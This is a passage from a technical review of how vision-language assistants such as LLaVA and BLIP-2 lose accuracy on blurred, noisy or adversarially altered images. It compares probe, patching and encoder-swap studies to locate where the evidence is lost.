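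The team attributes the loss on breeds to the training data. Only about 1,100 of the 665,000 examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 (0.17%) concern dog breeds. A larger language model improved accuracy but still left it well below the encoder probe. LLaVA-NEXT named 31.0% of the breeds with 7 billion parameters and 49.4% with 34 billion, while the probe stayed at 90% to 91%.

### The same probes on degraded pictures

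The team tested degraded pictures on one of the easier tasks, naming one of 15 objects in photographs from the standard Pascal VOC collection. They applied their seven treatments and averaged the results. Each cell below gives the accuracy in per cent on the original pictures and then on the degraded ones.

| Model | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Output probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
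| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 57.6 → 57.5 | 38.0 → 38.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 95.9 | 95.0 → 90.5 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 89.3 | 91.0 → 87.7 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3 → 89.7 | 96.6 → 88.2 | 94.1 → 87.3 | 94.1 → 87.3 |

Degradation lowered LLaVA-NEXT's scores by 7.6 points at the encoder, 8.4 at the projector and 6.8 in its answers. The answers scored 3.2 points below the encoder probe on sharp pictures (97.3 − 94.1) and 2.4 points below it on degraded ones (89.7 − 87.3). If the later parts had added to the damage, that gap would have widened. The loss from degradation is therefore already present at the encoder, at least as far as a linear probe can measure it. The slight narrowing means little, because with 2,100 test pictures the standard error of a single score near 90% is about 0.65 points.

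Each of the seven types of degradation shows the same pattern as the average. Gaussian noise did the most harm, lowering LLaVA-NEXT's scores to 85.5% for the encoder probe and 83.0% for its answers. Snow did the least, with scores of 94.0% and 92.9%. The gap between probe and answers was at most 3.2 points for any type.

The projector added little to the loss already present at the encoder: 0.8 points in BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NEXT, 0.5 in LLaVA-1.5 and nothing in InstructBLIP. Chandhok and colleagues nevertheless describe it as the least robust stage. The BLIP models were already more stable before the projector, probably because they use a larger encoder. Their encoder probes fell by less than 3 points, compared with 6.0 and 7.6 for the LLaVA models. Chandhok and colleagues instead credit the BLIP models' stability to their projector, a small transformer called a Q-Former.

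### Why the answers fell less than the features

In every model, accuracy fell less for the answers than for the encoder probe. The simplest interpretation is that the encoder loses information and later stages don't make the loss worse. The language model may also compensate for part of it. Chandhok and colleagues favour the explanation already given for BLIP-2, that the answers look robust only because little visual information reaches them even when the images are sharp.

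A rough calculation helps compare these explanations. If degradation spoils images at random and the assistant gets every spoiled image wrong, it loses accuracy only on images it would otherwise have got right. Its accuracy should therefore fall by the encoder's drop multiplied by the assistant's accuracy on the original images. For LLaVA-NEXT, that is 7.6 × 0.941 ≈ 7.2 points.

| Model | Encoder probe's drop | Predicted drop in answers | Actual drop in answers |
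|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 2.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 7.6 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Loss at the encoder is enough to explain LLaVA-NEXT's result. BLIP-2's result fits the team's explanation. The model already gets 62% of the original images wrong, so degradation can make it lose few correct answers, and the remaining difference is about the size of the sampling error.

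LLaVA-1.5's score fell by only about half the predicted amount, which is harder to explain. Compensation could account for this, but LLaVA-NEXT, which has the same type of encoder and a language model from the same family, shows little sign of it. It seems more likely that LLaVA-1.5 was already failing on many of the pictures that degradation spoils. LLaVA-NEXT scored 3.9 points higher on the original pictures, but the two scored almost the same on the degraded ones, at 87.3% and 87.4%.

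Averages can't show at which stage the loss appears, because the encoder probe and the assistant could fail on different pictures. A better analysis would record, for each photograph, whether degradation changed the probe's label, the assistant's answer, or both.

### Harder tasks and harsher changes

Naming one of 15 everyday objects is a coarse task. It requires less than 4 bits of information, and a dog still looks different from a bus after a good deal of blur. The team did not run the breed or species tests on degraded pictures. Blur would remove details such as the shape of a whippet's ear much sooner, so the encoder's drop could be much larger on those tests. That drop might hardly show in the answers, since LLaVA-1.5 named few breeds correctly even in sharp photographs. The paper also doesn't state how severe its degradations were.

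Some harsher changes, which the team made to photographs from another collection, COCO, give an idea of what else can happen. One cut each picture into a four-by-four grid and shuffled the pieces, another kept only the outlines, and a third replaced the object with a silhouette and left the background alone. These are LLaVA-NEXT's scores:

| Picture | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Written answer | Encoder minus answer |
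|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 74.5% | 67.5% | 10.0 |
| Pieces shuffled | 73.5% | 70.1% | 65.2% | 8.3 |
| Outlines only | 62.0% | 60.1% | 52.4% | 9.6 |
| Object as silhouette | 63.7% | 59.7% | 41.1% | 22.6 |

Reducing images to outlines had the same kind of effect as noise and blur, but a larger one. The encoder probe lost 15.5 points and the answers lost 15.1, so the gap between them barely changed. Outlines keep an object's shape but remove its texture and colour. They did far more harm than shuffling, which keeps texture but breaks up the shape. The team concludes that these assistants rely more on texture than on shape. That would explain why noise and blur cause losses at the encoder, since both degrade texture.

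Silhouettes did not fit this pattern. The encoder probe lost 13.8 points and the answers lost 26.4, so about half the loss came after the encoder. The features apparently still contained clues to the hidden object, in its outline or surroundings, that the assistant did not use. The stage where the loss appears therefore depends on the kind of damage, and may also depend on how the probe was trained, since a probe trained on COCO labels can learn which backgrounds usually go with which objects.

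### What a probe score leaves open

When the labels were shuffled, the probe on LLaVA-NEXT's encoder scored 4.7% on dog breeds, 25.4% on spatial relations and 23.8% on counting. These scores are all at or below chance, so the probe's scores with the real labels reflect information in the encoder's vectors. But this control doesn't make a probe's scores comparable to an assistant's.

The breed probe was trained on 1,500 labelled photographs of just the 15 breeds in the test, while LLaVA-1.5 had seen about 1,100 examples on the whole subject among 665,000 others. Part of the 65-point gap therefore reflects the probe's specialised training. *Seen but Unsaid* shows one way to reduce this problem. In its test, a model matches a marked shape in one picture with one of four candidates, A to D, in another. The team adjusted the model's scores for the four letters with a small classifier fitted on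 separate examples, which corrects for habits such as preferring "B". They then compared the adjusted output with a probe on the vectors from which the model generates its answer. The gap vanished for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on shapes with familiar names, but about 20 points remained for the 8-billion-parameter version.

That remaining gap shows the difference between information that can be decoded from the vectors and information that the model uses. The same team removed the part of the vectors that lay along the probe's directions, and in other tests doubled or quadrupled it, but accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The vectors contained the answer that the probe decoded, but the model's output did not depend on it. A VELens score likewise can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it.

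Probes can also understate what a stage contains. On spatial relations, LLaVA-1.5 with a 13-billion-parameter language model scored 74.0%, while probes on its encoder and projector scored 50.5% and 49.0%. Vicuna scored 25.6% without pictures, so guessing from language can't explain the difference. By the data processing inequality, the features must have carried at least as much information as the answers used. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder lost the spatial information and that better training data let the language model recover some of it. The simpler explanation is that their probe missed the information because of the averaging. In V2R-Bench, a probe also missed arrow directions that LLaVA-1.5 could name.

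A probe's accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy the features support, so a drop in the probe's accuracy doesn't prove that the features support less. The probe on LLaVA-NEXT's encoder features fell from 97.3% on sharp pictures to 89.7% on degraded ones, but the features might support 99% and 97%.

A probe trained only on sharp images can fail on degraded ones just because the vectors have moved, and *Response Wide Shut?* doesn't state whether the probes' training data included degraded images.

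Piórczyński and colleagues found that applying their statistical correction to the projector's outputs repaired most of the damage for a linear probe that used one averaged vector per image, but none of it for the assistants' own answers.

Averaging explains the difference. Suppose an image has four visual tokens, and blur shifts one number in each by 1.5, −0.5, 1.5 and −0.5. The average shifts by 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from that number in each token restores the average, so the probe recovers. But the language model uses the separate tokens, which are still off by 1, −1, 1 and −1, and their mean squared error has only fallen from 1.25 to 1.

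The team split the real shifts in the same way. Let δᵢₜ be the change in token t of picture i, for N pictures with T tokens each. Let μ be the average change overall, μₜ the average at position t and mᵢ the average within picture i. Then

Σ |δᵢₜ|² = NT |μ|² + N Σ |μₜ − μ|² + T Σ |mᵢ − μ|² + Σ |δᵢₜ − μₜ − mᵢ + μ|²

The terms on the right divide the change into four parts: one shared by all tokens, one that depends on position, one that depends on the picture, and one specific to a single token in a single picture. The last part was the largest at every layer the team examined. After averaging over a picture's tokens, the shared part was the largest almost everywhere.

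The probes in *Response Wide Shut?* also use averaged vectors. Some of the drop in their performance may come from a shared shift in the vectors that a simple correction would undo. The probes may also miss damage to individual tokens, which matters a great deal for reading small print or counting.

### Copying clean vectors into a degraded run

Activation patching tests what the model uses by changing its internal vectors and observing the answer. For the whippet, it would work like this:

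1. Run the assistant on the sharp photograph and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on the blurred copy with the same question.
3. At one chosen layer, overwrite some of the vectors with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and see whether the answer changes from "greyhound" to "whippet".

The result can be a count of corrected answers or a restoration score, which measures how far the patch moves the probability of the right answer:

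score = (p_patched − p_degraded) / (p_clean − p_degraded)

If "whippet" has a probability of 0.80 with the sharp photograph, 0.05 with the blurred one and 0.50 after the patch, the score is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

Patching clean visual tokens over all the blurred ones at the language model's input always restores the clean answer in a LLaVA-type model, because the two runs differ only in those tokens. The restored answer therefore can't show whether the blurred tokens lacked the evidence or held it in a form the language model couldn't use. Patching becomes informative when researchers replace only some of the tokens, or replace them at a later layer.

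### Two routes through the language model

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* reports that the location of the evidence inside the language model depends on the question. Its main experiments paired pictures that require different answers to the same question and copied vectors from the run on one picture into the run on the other. This was done separately for the visual tokens and the words of the question, mainly in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

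For questions about what an object is, the evidence stayed in the visual tokens until the late layers, where it moved to the final position. When the vectors of the question's words were replaced at every layer, 96.7% of the answers on natural photographs still followed the picture. For questions about spatial relations, the evidence moved into the question's words in the middle layers, and 91.4% of the answers followed the replacement vectors.

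A clean patch to the visual tokens could therefore repair a degraded picture until late in the model if the user asks what something is, but only in the earlier layers if the user asks where it is. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also moved object naming towards the route through the question's words, and Chandhok and colleagues listed them in their prompts.

The team also found that the models could switch routes. Blocking the final position's attention to the visual tokens barely reduced performance on any task, even object naming, which normally relies on that connection. The copied vectors for the question's words had no influence on object naming when a real picture was present, but they were enough in the run on random noise, which offered no competing evidence. The team warns that corrupted-image experiments can therefore show what a model could do rather than what it normally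 does.

A mildly blurred photograph falls between these cases because it still supplies some visual evidence. The team tested pure noise, black pictures and white pictures but not moderate degradation, so their results don't show which route a model uses for a blurry photograph. *Where To Look?* (2026), which traces causes inside vision encoders, reports that the choice of corruption can change a component's measured contribution.

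### A signal in the middle layers

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, studied 200 errors from each of three assistants on POPE, which asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The images were not degraded. Zhang used the logit lens to look for the right answer in the middle layers, at the last position of the question. The right answer ranked first in at least one of these layers in 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5's errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's and 68.5% of InternVL3's.

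LLaVA-1.5's errors suggest that much of this signal may not be visual evidence. The model wrongly answered "no" in 148 cases and "yes" in 52. The middle layers showed the right answer in all 148 wrong "no" cases but in only about one of the wrong "yes" cases. Adding their scores to the final ones corrected 85.9% of the wrong "no" answers that carried the signal and none of the wrong "yes" answers. Both results would also occur if the middle layers leaned towards "yes" whatever the picture showed.

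Zhang then used patching to test whether the signal affects the answer, copying vectors from another question that the model had answered correctly. Patching whole layers corrected 0 of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5, 0 of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang infers that the middle layers encode the answer without causing the output.

The choice of donors weakens that inference. To keep the patch from simply transferring the donor's answer, Zhang required the donor's correct answer to be the opposite of the failed question's. If the correct answer is "yes" and the model wrote "no", the donor must be a question to which the model correctly answered "no". A vector copied from that run would tend to reinforce the mistake, so the patch would probably fail even if the middle layers controlled the answer.

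One attention head in InternVL3 was an exception: 26% of its patches corrected the answer. In a follow-up on new pairs, the head's own vectors corrected 32% and random vectors of the same size corrected 14%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.056). *Seen but Unsaid* provides better evidence that models can ignore a readable answer, because its edits changed the decoded signal directly.

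### Patches from the same photograph

Bhutani and colleagues avoided the donor problem by copying from the sharp version of the same photograph. They did this in seven models, degrading the photographs enough to lower accuracy by about 15 points.

Inside the encoder, a few patches mattered most. The team ranked the patches by multiplying how much degradation had changed each patch's vector by that vector's estimated influence on the clean answer. In four models with an encoder, restoring the top 12 to 23 patches recovered half as many answers as restoring all of them. When patches were chosen at random, it took four to fifteen times as many to recover the same number of answers.

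Piórczyński and colleagues found no small group of patches that accounted for a disproportionate share of the effect. The two results may differ because Bhutani and colleagues ranked the patches separately for each question and kept only questions whose answers degradation had changed. Piórczyński and colleagues also restored the output of one attention step or one feed-forward step in the encoder at a time. Apart from one component near the projector in Ovis2, no single step recovered more than about half of the lost accuracy, and the best location differed between models. When they moved all the tokens at one layer part of the way back to their clean values, accuracy recovered in proportion. The damage therefore seems to build up over many layers of the encoder.

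Bhutani and colleagues looked for the language model layer after which restoring the visual tokens corrects less than half as many answers as restoring them at the input does. This layer varied from model to model but hardly depended on the type of degradation. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, it differed by at most 1.44 layers between blur, noise and low light.

The team also estimated the boundary without degrading any images. They replaced the visual tokens of sharp pictures with those of a plain grey image at successive layers, and recorded the layer at which at least half of the answers that needed the picture survived the swap. After adding the typical delay seen in the other models, they predicted the boundary with an average error of 1.53 layers, compared with 3.65 for a method that assumed the same relative depth in every model. The boundary therefore probably marks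 the point by which the language model has taken the information it uses from the visual tokens, whether the picture is sharp or not. Real dark photographs may differ slightly, because the grey-image test put this point two to three layers earlier for them.

In the five models checked for this, linear probes and the logit lens could still read the evidence after the boundary, where restoring the visual tokens no longer changed the answer. A probe on those layers would therefore detect the evidence even though the model could no longer use it from there.

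A further test helps separate information lost in the picture from information lost in the network. The team ran noisy photographs through Restormer, a program that removes noise without access to the sharp original, and gave the cleaned pictures to two assistants. This corrected 57% of the noise errors that a clean patch could repair in LLaVA-1.5, and 70% of those in Qwen2-VL. Some corrections may be lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice, and Restormer adds learned information about what photographs usually look like. Still, in most of these cases the noisy file probably contained enough evidence for the right answer, and the assistant failed to extract it.

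## What happens when one component is exchanged

Researchers use probes and patches to examine one finished assistant. They can also build two assistants that differ in a single part, give both the same degraded pictures, and compare how much accuracy each loses. If changing only the encoder halves the drop, the drop depends on the encoder. If the drop hardly changes with the encoder but shrinks with a larger language model, it depends on the language model.

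### A two-by-two experiment

Suppose a team has two vision encoders, an ordinary one and a robust one whose training included noisy and blurry pictures, and two language models, one small and one large. It trains all four combinations as assistants and tests each on sharp pictures and on blurred copies.

| Invented accuracy, sharp → blurred | Small language model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
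| Ordinary encoder | 70% → 50% (drop 20) | 80% → 64% (drop 16) |
| Sturdy encoder | 66% → 56% (drop 10) | 76% → 68% (drop 8) |

A part's main effect is how much the drop changes, on average, when that part is exchanged. The average drop is 18 points with the ordinary encoder and 9 with the sturdy one, so the encoder's main effect is 9 points. The average drop is 15 points with the small language model and 12 with the large one, so the language model's main effect is 3 points.

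The interaction measures whether the benefit of one part depends on the other. The large language model cuts the drop by 4 points with the ordinary encoder but by only 2 with the sturdy one:

interaction = (20 − 16) − (10 − 8) = 2

The compensation view predicts a positive interaction, since a strong language model has more to make up for when the features are worse. A negative interaction would mean that the large language model reduces the drop more with the sturdy encoder, perhaps because it needs decent features before its extra ability helps. Calculating the interaction requires results from all four assistants, and most published experiments cover only one row or one column.

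The table also shows that an assistant can lose more to blur and still score higher on blurred pictures. The ordinary encoder with the large language model scores 64% on them, while the sturdy encoder with the small language model scores 56%, although the first combination has the larger drop. The score is therefore the measure to use when choosing an assistant for blurry photographs, but finding where the damage arises also requires the drop.

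### Why an exchange changes more than one thing

Researchers can rarely exchange one component without changing anything else. They have to retrain the projector each time, and the result depends on how well that training works.

Lee and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by joining one frozen encoder to Qwen3 language models of 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with a newly trained projector for each. They trained the projectors in two rounds, first on conversations about pictures and then on maths problems drawn as pictures. After the first round, the 32-billion-parameter assistant beat the 4-billion-parameter one by 17.9 points on MMMU-Pro. After the second, its lead was 11.5 points. The encoder and language models did not change between rounds, so about a third of the apparent advantage of size came from how the projectors had been trained.

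The team attributes the change to a loss of reasoning. Its first round of training used examples with empty reasoning, which trained the projectors to suppress the reasoning that these language models normally write before an answer. The effect was strongest in the smallest model, which wrote any reasoning in only 19% of its answers on MMMU-Pro, against 62% for the largest. The second round, which rewarded worked solutions, mostly restored the reasoning.

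Using the same training recipe for every assistant doesn't solve the problem either. In the Qwen3 runs, the training error plateaued for hundreds of steps and then fell sharply, at around step 700 of 2,048 for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models and step 1,100 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The largest model had less time to improve after the drop, which may be one reason it scored slightly below the 14-billion-parameter model on MMMU-Pro.

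Exchanging a component also changes accuracy on clean images, which limits how much accuracy the assistant can lose when images are degraded. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with one trained to resist adversarial perturbations. The score for clean images on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, fell from 44.1% to 24.3%.

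Differences in resolution and training method add further noise. *Robust-LLaVA* reports a CIDEr score of 126.5 for captions written by LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, report 121.3 for nominally the same combination. Although no component was exchanged, the scores differ by about five points, probably mostly because they tuned the language model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They also retrained two rival encoders at 336 by 336 pixels because the original 224 by 224 versions would have been at a disadvantage against CLIP.

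### Encoders trained on adversarial pictures

*Robust-LLaVA* reports the most detailed encoder exchange that includes ordinary degradation. The main encoder's developers had trained it on adversarial images, first using a huge collection of captioned images and then ImageNet's labelled photographs. Malik and colleagues kept Vicuna-7B as the language model and followed LLaVA's two-stage training with a new projector.

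They compared this assistant with LLaVA using ordinary CLIP and with LLaVA using FARE, a version of CLIP that another team had fine-tuned on adversarial images. FARE's training keeps its features close to CLIP's so that it can replace CLIP in a finished assistant without training a new projector.

The team then applied 15 common types of degradation to photographs from COCO and scored the captions. For each type, they reported the percentage of the score lost between the mildest and the most severe version:

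drop = (S₁ − S₅) / S₁ × 100

S₁ is the score at severity 1 and S₅ the score at severity 5. The drop leaves out any damage that has already happened at severity 1. If an assistant scores 100 on clean images, 80 at severity 1 and 60 at severity 5, its drop is 25%, although it has lost 40% of its clean score.

| Drop in caption score, severity 1 to 5 | CLIP | FARE | *Robust-LLaVA* (largest encoder) |
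|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 58.9% | 70.1% | 48.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9% | 55.7% | 27.9% |
| JPEG compression | 10.7% | 7.7% | 2.2% |
| Defocus blur | 26.6% | 61.4% | 45.9% |
| Fog | 14.5% | 84.3% | 56.7% |
| Reduced contrast | 31.2% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Average of all 15 types | 24.3% | 51.6% | 34.2% |

The choice of encoder evidently matters a great deal. When contrast was reduced, the assistant with ordinary CLIP lost less than a third of its score, while the one with the robust encoder lost almost all of it. Both received the same images, so the images must still have contained much of the information needed for a caption. Either the robust encoder or the projector and language model that the team had fitted to it failed to extract that information.

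The robust encoder did better on glass blur, elastic warping, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and impulse noise, all of which alter fine detail. This fits with adversarial training, which exposes an encoder to small changes in individual pixels. Fog and reduced contrast change the whole picture, and the robust encoder's training apparently did little to prepare it for them. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the average losses were closer, at 12.7% for CLIP and 14.3% for the robust encoder. The robust encoder lost less on seven of the 15 types of degradation.

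Malik and colleagues write that ordinary CLIP achieved the highest performance under every type of degradation. This may well be true of the scores, because CLIP started higher, with captions scoring 126.5 on clean photographs against 110.4 with the robust encoder. If the severity-1 scores were about the same as these, CLIP would still lead by roughly 113 to 108 under JPEG compression at severity 5, although it had lost a much larger share of its score. The claim can't refer to the drops, since CLIP's was larger for five types of degradation on COCO.

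Glass blur may be an exception. The same estimate gives CLIP about 52 at severity 5 and the robust encoder about 57. For CLIP to still score higher at severity 5, the robust assistant's score at severity 1 would have to be below 80% of CLIP's, and on clean photographs it was 87%. The paper tabulates only the percentage drops, so the scores behind its statement are uncertain.

The encoders differ in size, which complicates the comparison. CLIP has 304 million parameters and the largest robust encoder about a billion. FARE is the same size as CLIP, but it was paired with a projector and language model that had learned from CLIP's original features. Its heavy losses could therefore come from its own features or from a mismatch with those components. Malik and colleagues attribute the losses to the tuning, which they think damaged CLIP's ability to generalise.

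### Does the language model use the better encoder?

Malik and colleagues trained an assistant that received features from both ordinary CLIP and the large robust encoder, through separate projectors, so the language model could draw on either. They then attacked it with adversarial pictures in which no colour value changed by more than 4 steps out of 255. Under this kind of attack, the assistant with both encoders scored 18.1 on captions, compared with 93.2 for the assistant with only the robust encoder and 12.4 for the one with only CLIP.

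The team concludes that an assistant is only as robust as its weakest encoder. The result also suggests that adding good features is not enough. The attack targeted both encoders, so it will have changed the robust encoder's features somewhat. But those features had supported good captions when attacked directly, so they probably still described the scene. The assistant used CLIP's misleading features instead. On clean pictures, the pair scored 125.9, almost the same as CLIP alone, so the projectors and the language model had probably learned to rely on CLIP.

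This is a utilization failure in an assistant whose CLIP encoder was also failing. It is unclear whether blur would have the same effect, since it doesn't push features towards a particular wrong description.

### A comparison at equal size

The main encoder in the 2026 study, AdvXLCLIP-L, has the same size and architecture as the CLIP encoder it replaces. Its developers trained it on adversarial pictures with captions, without the later ImageNet stage. Malik and colleagues found that it nearly matched CLIP on clean pictures. The assistant averaged 96.1 with AdvXLCLIP-L and 100.3 with CLIP over two captioning sets, and 51.9% and 54.6% respectively over four sets of questions.

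Under the strongest attack, the assistant with CLIP scored 1.1 on captions and answered no questions correctly. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it scored 41.6 on captions and answered 25.9% of questions correctly. The encoders are the same size and have similar scores on clean images, so neither size nor clean-image performance can explain the difference. An assistant's resistance to adversarial images therefore seems to depend mainly on how its encoder was trained.

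The team also tested whether adversarial pictures computed against one assistant would fool another with the same kind of language model but a different encoder. Pictures computed against LLaVA with CLIP, with colour values changed by up to 8 steps, cut that assistant's caption score from 126.5 to 2.0. On the same pictures, the assistant with the largest ImageNet-tuned robust encoder scored 109.8, against 110.4 on clean pictures. The pictures hardly affected the assistant with FARE either, although FARE began as a copy of CLIP. Attacks on the FARE assistant did transfer to the CLIP one, whose score fell to 44.9. The team concludes that the encoder largely determines whether an attack transfers. Most of these figures fit that conclusion, although attacks transferred between CLIP and FARE in only one direction.

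Tests on adversarial images probably overstate the encoder's role in failures on ordinary blurred images. The attack software works backwards through the encoder to find its particular weaknesses, while camera shake blurs an image without targeting them. In the 2025 results, the large robust encoder held up far better than CLIP under attack but lost much more of its caption score to fog, so resistance to attack may be a poor guide to resistance to ordinary degradation.

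The 2026 study also tested random noise, which is closer to ordinary degradation than an adversarial attack is. Moderate noise added to unaltered photographs barely changed the scores of the assistant with CLIP. Adding the same kind of noise to adversarial pictures improved the assistant's answers and moved the features back towards those of the clean pictures, raising the average cosine similarity after the projector from 0.53 to 0.71. On the adversarial pictures, the noise helped more than it harmed because it disrupted a signal that the attack had tuned precisely.

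### Exchanging the language model

In an early study of which design choices protect assistants from adversarial images, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2024) found that replacing a language model of 7 billion parameters with one of 13 billion did not help. Rewording the prompt could make an assistant more robust, for instance by warning it that the image might have been altered. Malik and colleagues (2025) repeated the prompt test with a stronger attack. The best rewording raised the caption score of LLaVA with a CLIP encoder only from 3.0 to 5.3, still a near-total failure, while rewording raised the score of the assistant with the large robust encoder from 76.8 to as much as 87.7. The prompt can therefore help the language model use features that are still informative, but it did very little for features that the attack had ruined.

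Language-model size has a clearer effect on performance with undegraded images. *Downscaling Intelligence* (2026) reports that shrinking the language model weakens an assistant's perception as well as its reasoning. Lee and colleagues' results suggest the same for their Qwen3 series, which kept the encoder, projector design and training recipe constant. The two largest models in their comparison, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GLM-5.2, used the same encoder but different training configurations.

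| Language model (parameters) | MMMU-Pro | BLINK, six single-picture tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 31.9% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 41.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 43.4% | 52.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion) | 56.9% | 56.6% |
| GLM-5.2 (743 billion) | 56.8% | 50.9% |

BLINK tests skills such as judging relative depth and the position of objects, and guessing would give a score of 41.9%. Lee and colleagues describe perception on single pictures as levelling off early, but scores rise at every step of the Qwen3 series, by 8.2 points in all. Even so, the best assistant is only about 15 points above guessing. With the same encoder throughout, the language model seems to make a real but modest difference to how much an assistant gets from a sharp picture.

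Much of the gain on MMMU-Pro may reflect knowledge rather than visual ability. GLM-5.2 answered 42.3% of the questions correctly without the picture, more than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 did with it. The paper's discussion states that accuracy without the picture is about the same at all model sizes. This can be true only within the Qwen3 family, unless the smallest Qwen3 model also scored about 42% without pictures and lost about ten points when it was given them.

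For degraded images, the missing measurement is how the drop changes with the language model. Lee and colleagues tested degradation only on GLM-5.3, so their experiment fills a single cell of the two-by-two table. They measured the effect of increasing severity in a preliminary test on 180 questions, with the strength of the noise given as its standard deviation on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1:

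| Change to the picture | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Noise of 0.10 | 0.0 |
| Noise of 0.25 | −5.6 |
| Noise of 0.50 | −9.4 |
| Noise of 1.00 | −19.4 |
| Three times as bright | +1.1 |
| Six times as bright | −11.7 |
| Twelve times as bright | −16.7 |

They retested the harshest noise and the harshest brightening on the other 1,550 questions, so that a lucky choice of level could not inflate the result. Noise lowered accuracy to about the level of the control with no image in the prompt. Brightening lowered accuracy by 17.5 points. Turning the pictures grey made no clear difference, so few of the questions seem to depend on colour.

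The team could extend this test with fairly little extra work. It has already trained four Qwen3 assistants with the same encoder, and running the noisy pictures through each would show whether the drop in accuracy shrinks as the language model grows. The team would need to subtract each model's accuracy without pictures, since a larger language model can guess more of the answers.

### A projector that helps one language model and not another

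Lee and colleagues ran one experiment that tested all four combinations of two exchanged parts, but one of those parts was the projector and the pictures were clean. They repeated their single-skill projector training on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, which allows a comparison with GLM-5.2.

| Accuracy before → after training the projector | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3 (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the same part on two objects | 23.7% → 40.3% | 26.6% → 28.1% |
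| Matching parts with the same function | 23.8% → 33.8% | 19.2% → 16.9% |
| Matching art styles | 53.8% → 76.9% | 47.0% → 70.9% |
| Matching a point in two pictures | 26.2% → 56.4% | 26.2% → 53.5% |

Training the projector raised both assistants' scores by similar amounts on art styles and on matching points. On matching object parts, it helped GLM-5.2 by 16.5 points and Qwen3 by only 1.4, an interaction of about 15 points. An experiment with Qwen3 alone would have suggested that the projector was not the problem, or that the encoder's features couldn't support the task. GLM-5.2's gain rules out the second explanation, because both assistants received the same features. The team trained each projector only once per skill, and each BLINK task has only about 140 questions, so the exact size of the interaction is uncertain.

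The choice of language model can change how well a projector appears to work. With degraded images, a projector might pass on faint evidence in a form that one language model can use and another can't. Researchers who tested only the second would probably blame the encoder.

### Retraining one part

Retraining a component instead of exchanging it avoids some of the confounds, because the architecture stays the same. *Latent Denoising* retrained the language model and kept the encoder fixed, which had a modest effect under degradation. On GQA with noise at severity 5, the score fell 4.5 points for an assistant trained in the ordinary way and 3.1 points for the one trained to denoise, a drop almost a third smaller.

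Both assistants had the same encoder, so its features must already have contained the evidence for the extra right answers, unless those answers were better guesses. This directly supports the view that the language model fails to use some of the evidence when images are degraded. It is not a reason to attribute the remaining 3.1 points to the encoder, because a different training method might have recovered more.

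In a 2026 study, Malik and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and retrained the same parts, the projector and the language model, on adversarial pictures made to fool the whole assistant. They got a very different result with ordinary CLIP. The average caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the assistant still failed under the strongest attack. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training improved results under attack, raising the caption score from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%, but slightly lowered performance on clean pictures.

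Changing the encoder helped far more than retraining the parts after it. For captions under attack, the new encoder added about 40 points and the retraining about 2. For questions, the gains were about 26 and 4 points. This ranking is fairly convincing for adversarial images, but it would need to be tested on natural noise before being applied there. *Latent Denoising* gives no comparable figure for a better encoder.

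The training that failed with CLIP also ruined the assistant's performance on clean pictures, which CLIP represents well. This suggests that something went wrong with the training itself. When the team let the robust encoder change during adversarial training too, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. The assistant could in principle have done just as well by leaving the encoder unchanged, so the lower score must come from how the training proceeded. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence about what the features contain.

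### What a successful repair reveals

If retraining a part repairs an error, that part did not necessarily cause it. In the invented example, the projector computes h = 2a + 3b, and the leftover weight of 3 on b pushed the blurred whippet to −0.5, below the 0 at which the language model switches between the breeds.

Retraining any one of the three components would repair the failure, although only one of them is at fault. The projector could be retrained to compute h = 2a, which would give 1 for a blurred whippet and −1 for a blurred greyhound. The language model could learn to switch from greyhound to whippet at h = −1.25. It would then name blurred whippets (−0.5) and blurred greyhounds (−2.5) correctly, as well as sharp ones (2 and −2). The encoder could be retrained to keep b at 0 on blurred pictures.

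A repair shows where the evidence was still available. If retraining the language model alone corrects an answer, and the correction isn't a guess, the evidence reached the language model. If only a new encoder corrects it, the pixels contained the evidence, and the old encoder either lost it or stored it in a form that the later parts couldn't use. Telling those two cases apart requires retraining the later parts with the old encoder. If that doesn't correct the answer, the old encoder may have lost the evidence, or the training may have gone badly.

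The effort a repair takes also matters. If a small change to the projector recovers 10 points, and retraining the language model takes a hundred times as much data to recover the same amount, it would be reasonable to say that the encoder and language model were poorly matched and that the projector is the sensible place to fix the problem. This is an engineering judgement, and it can be right even when several components contribute to the failures.

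### Assistants without a separate encoder

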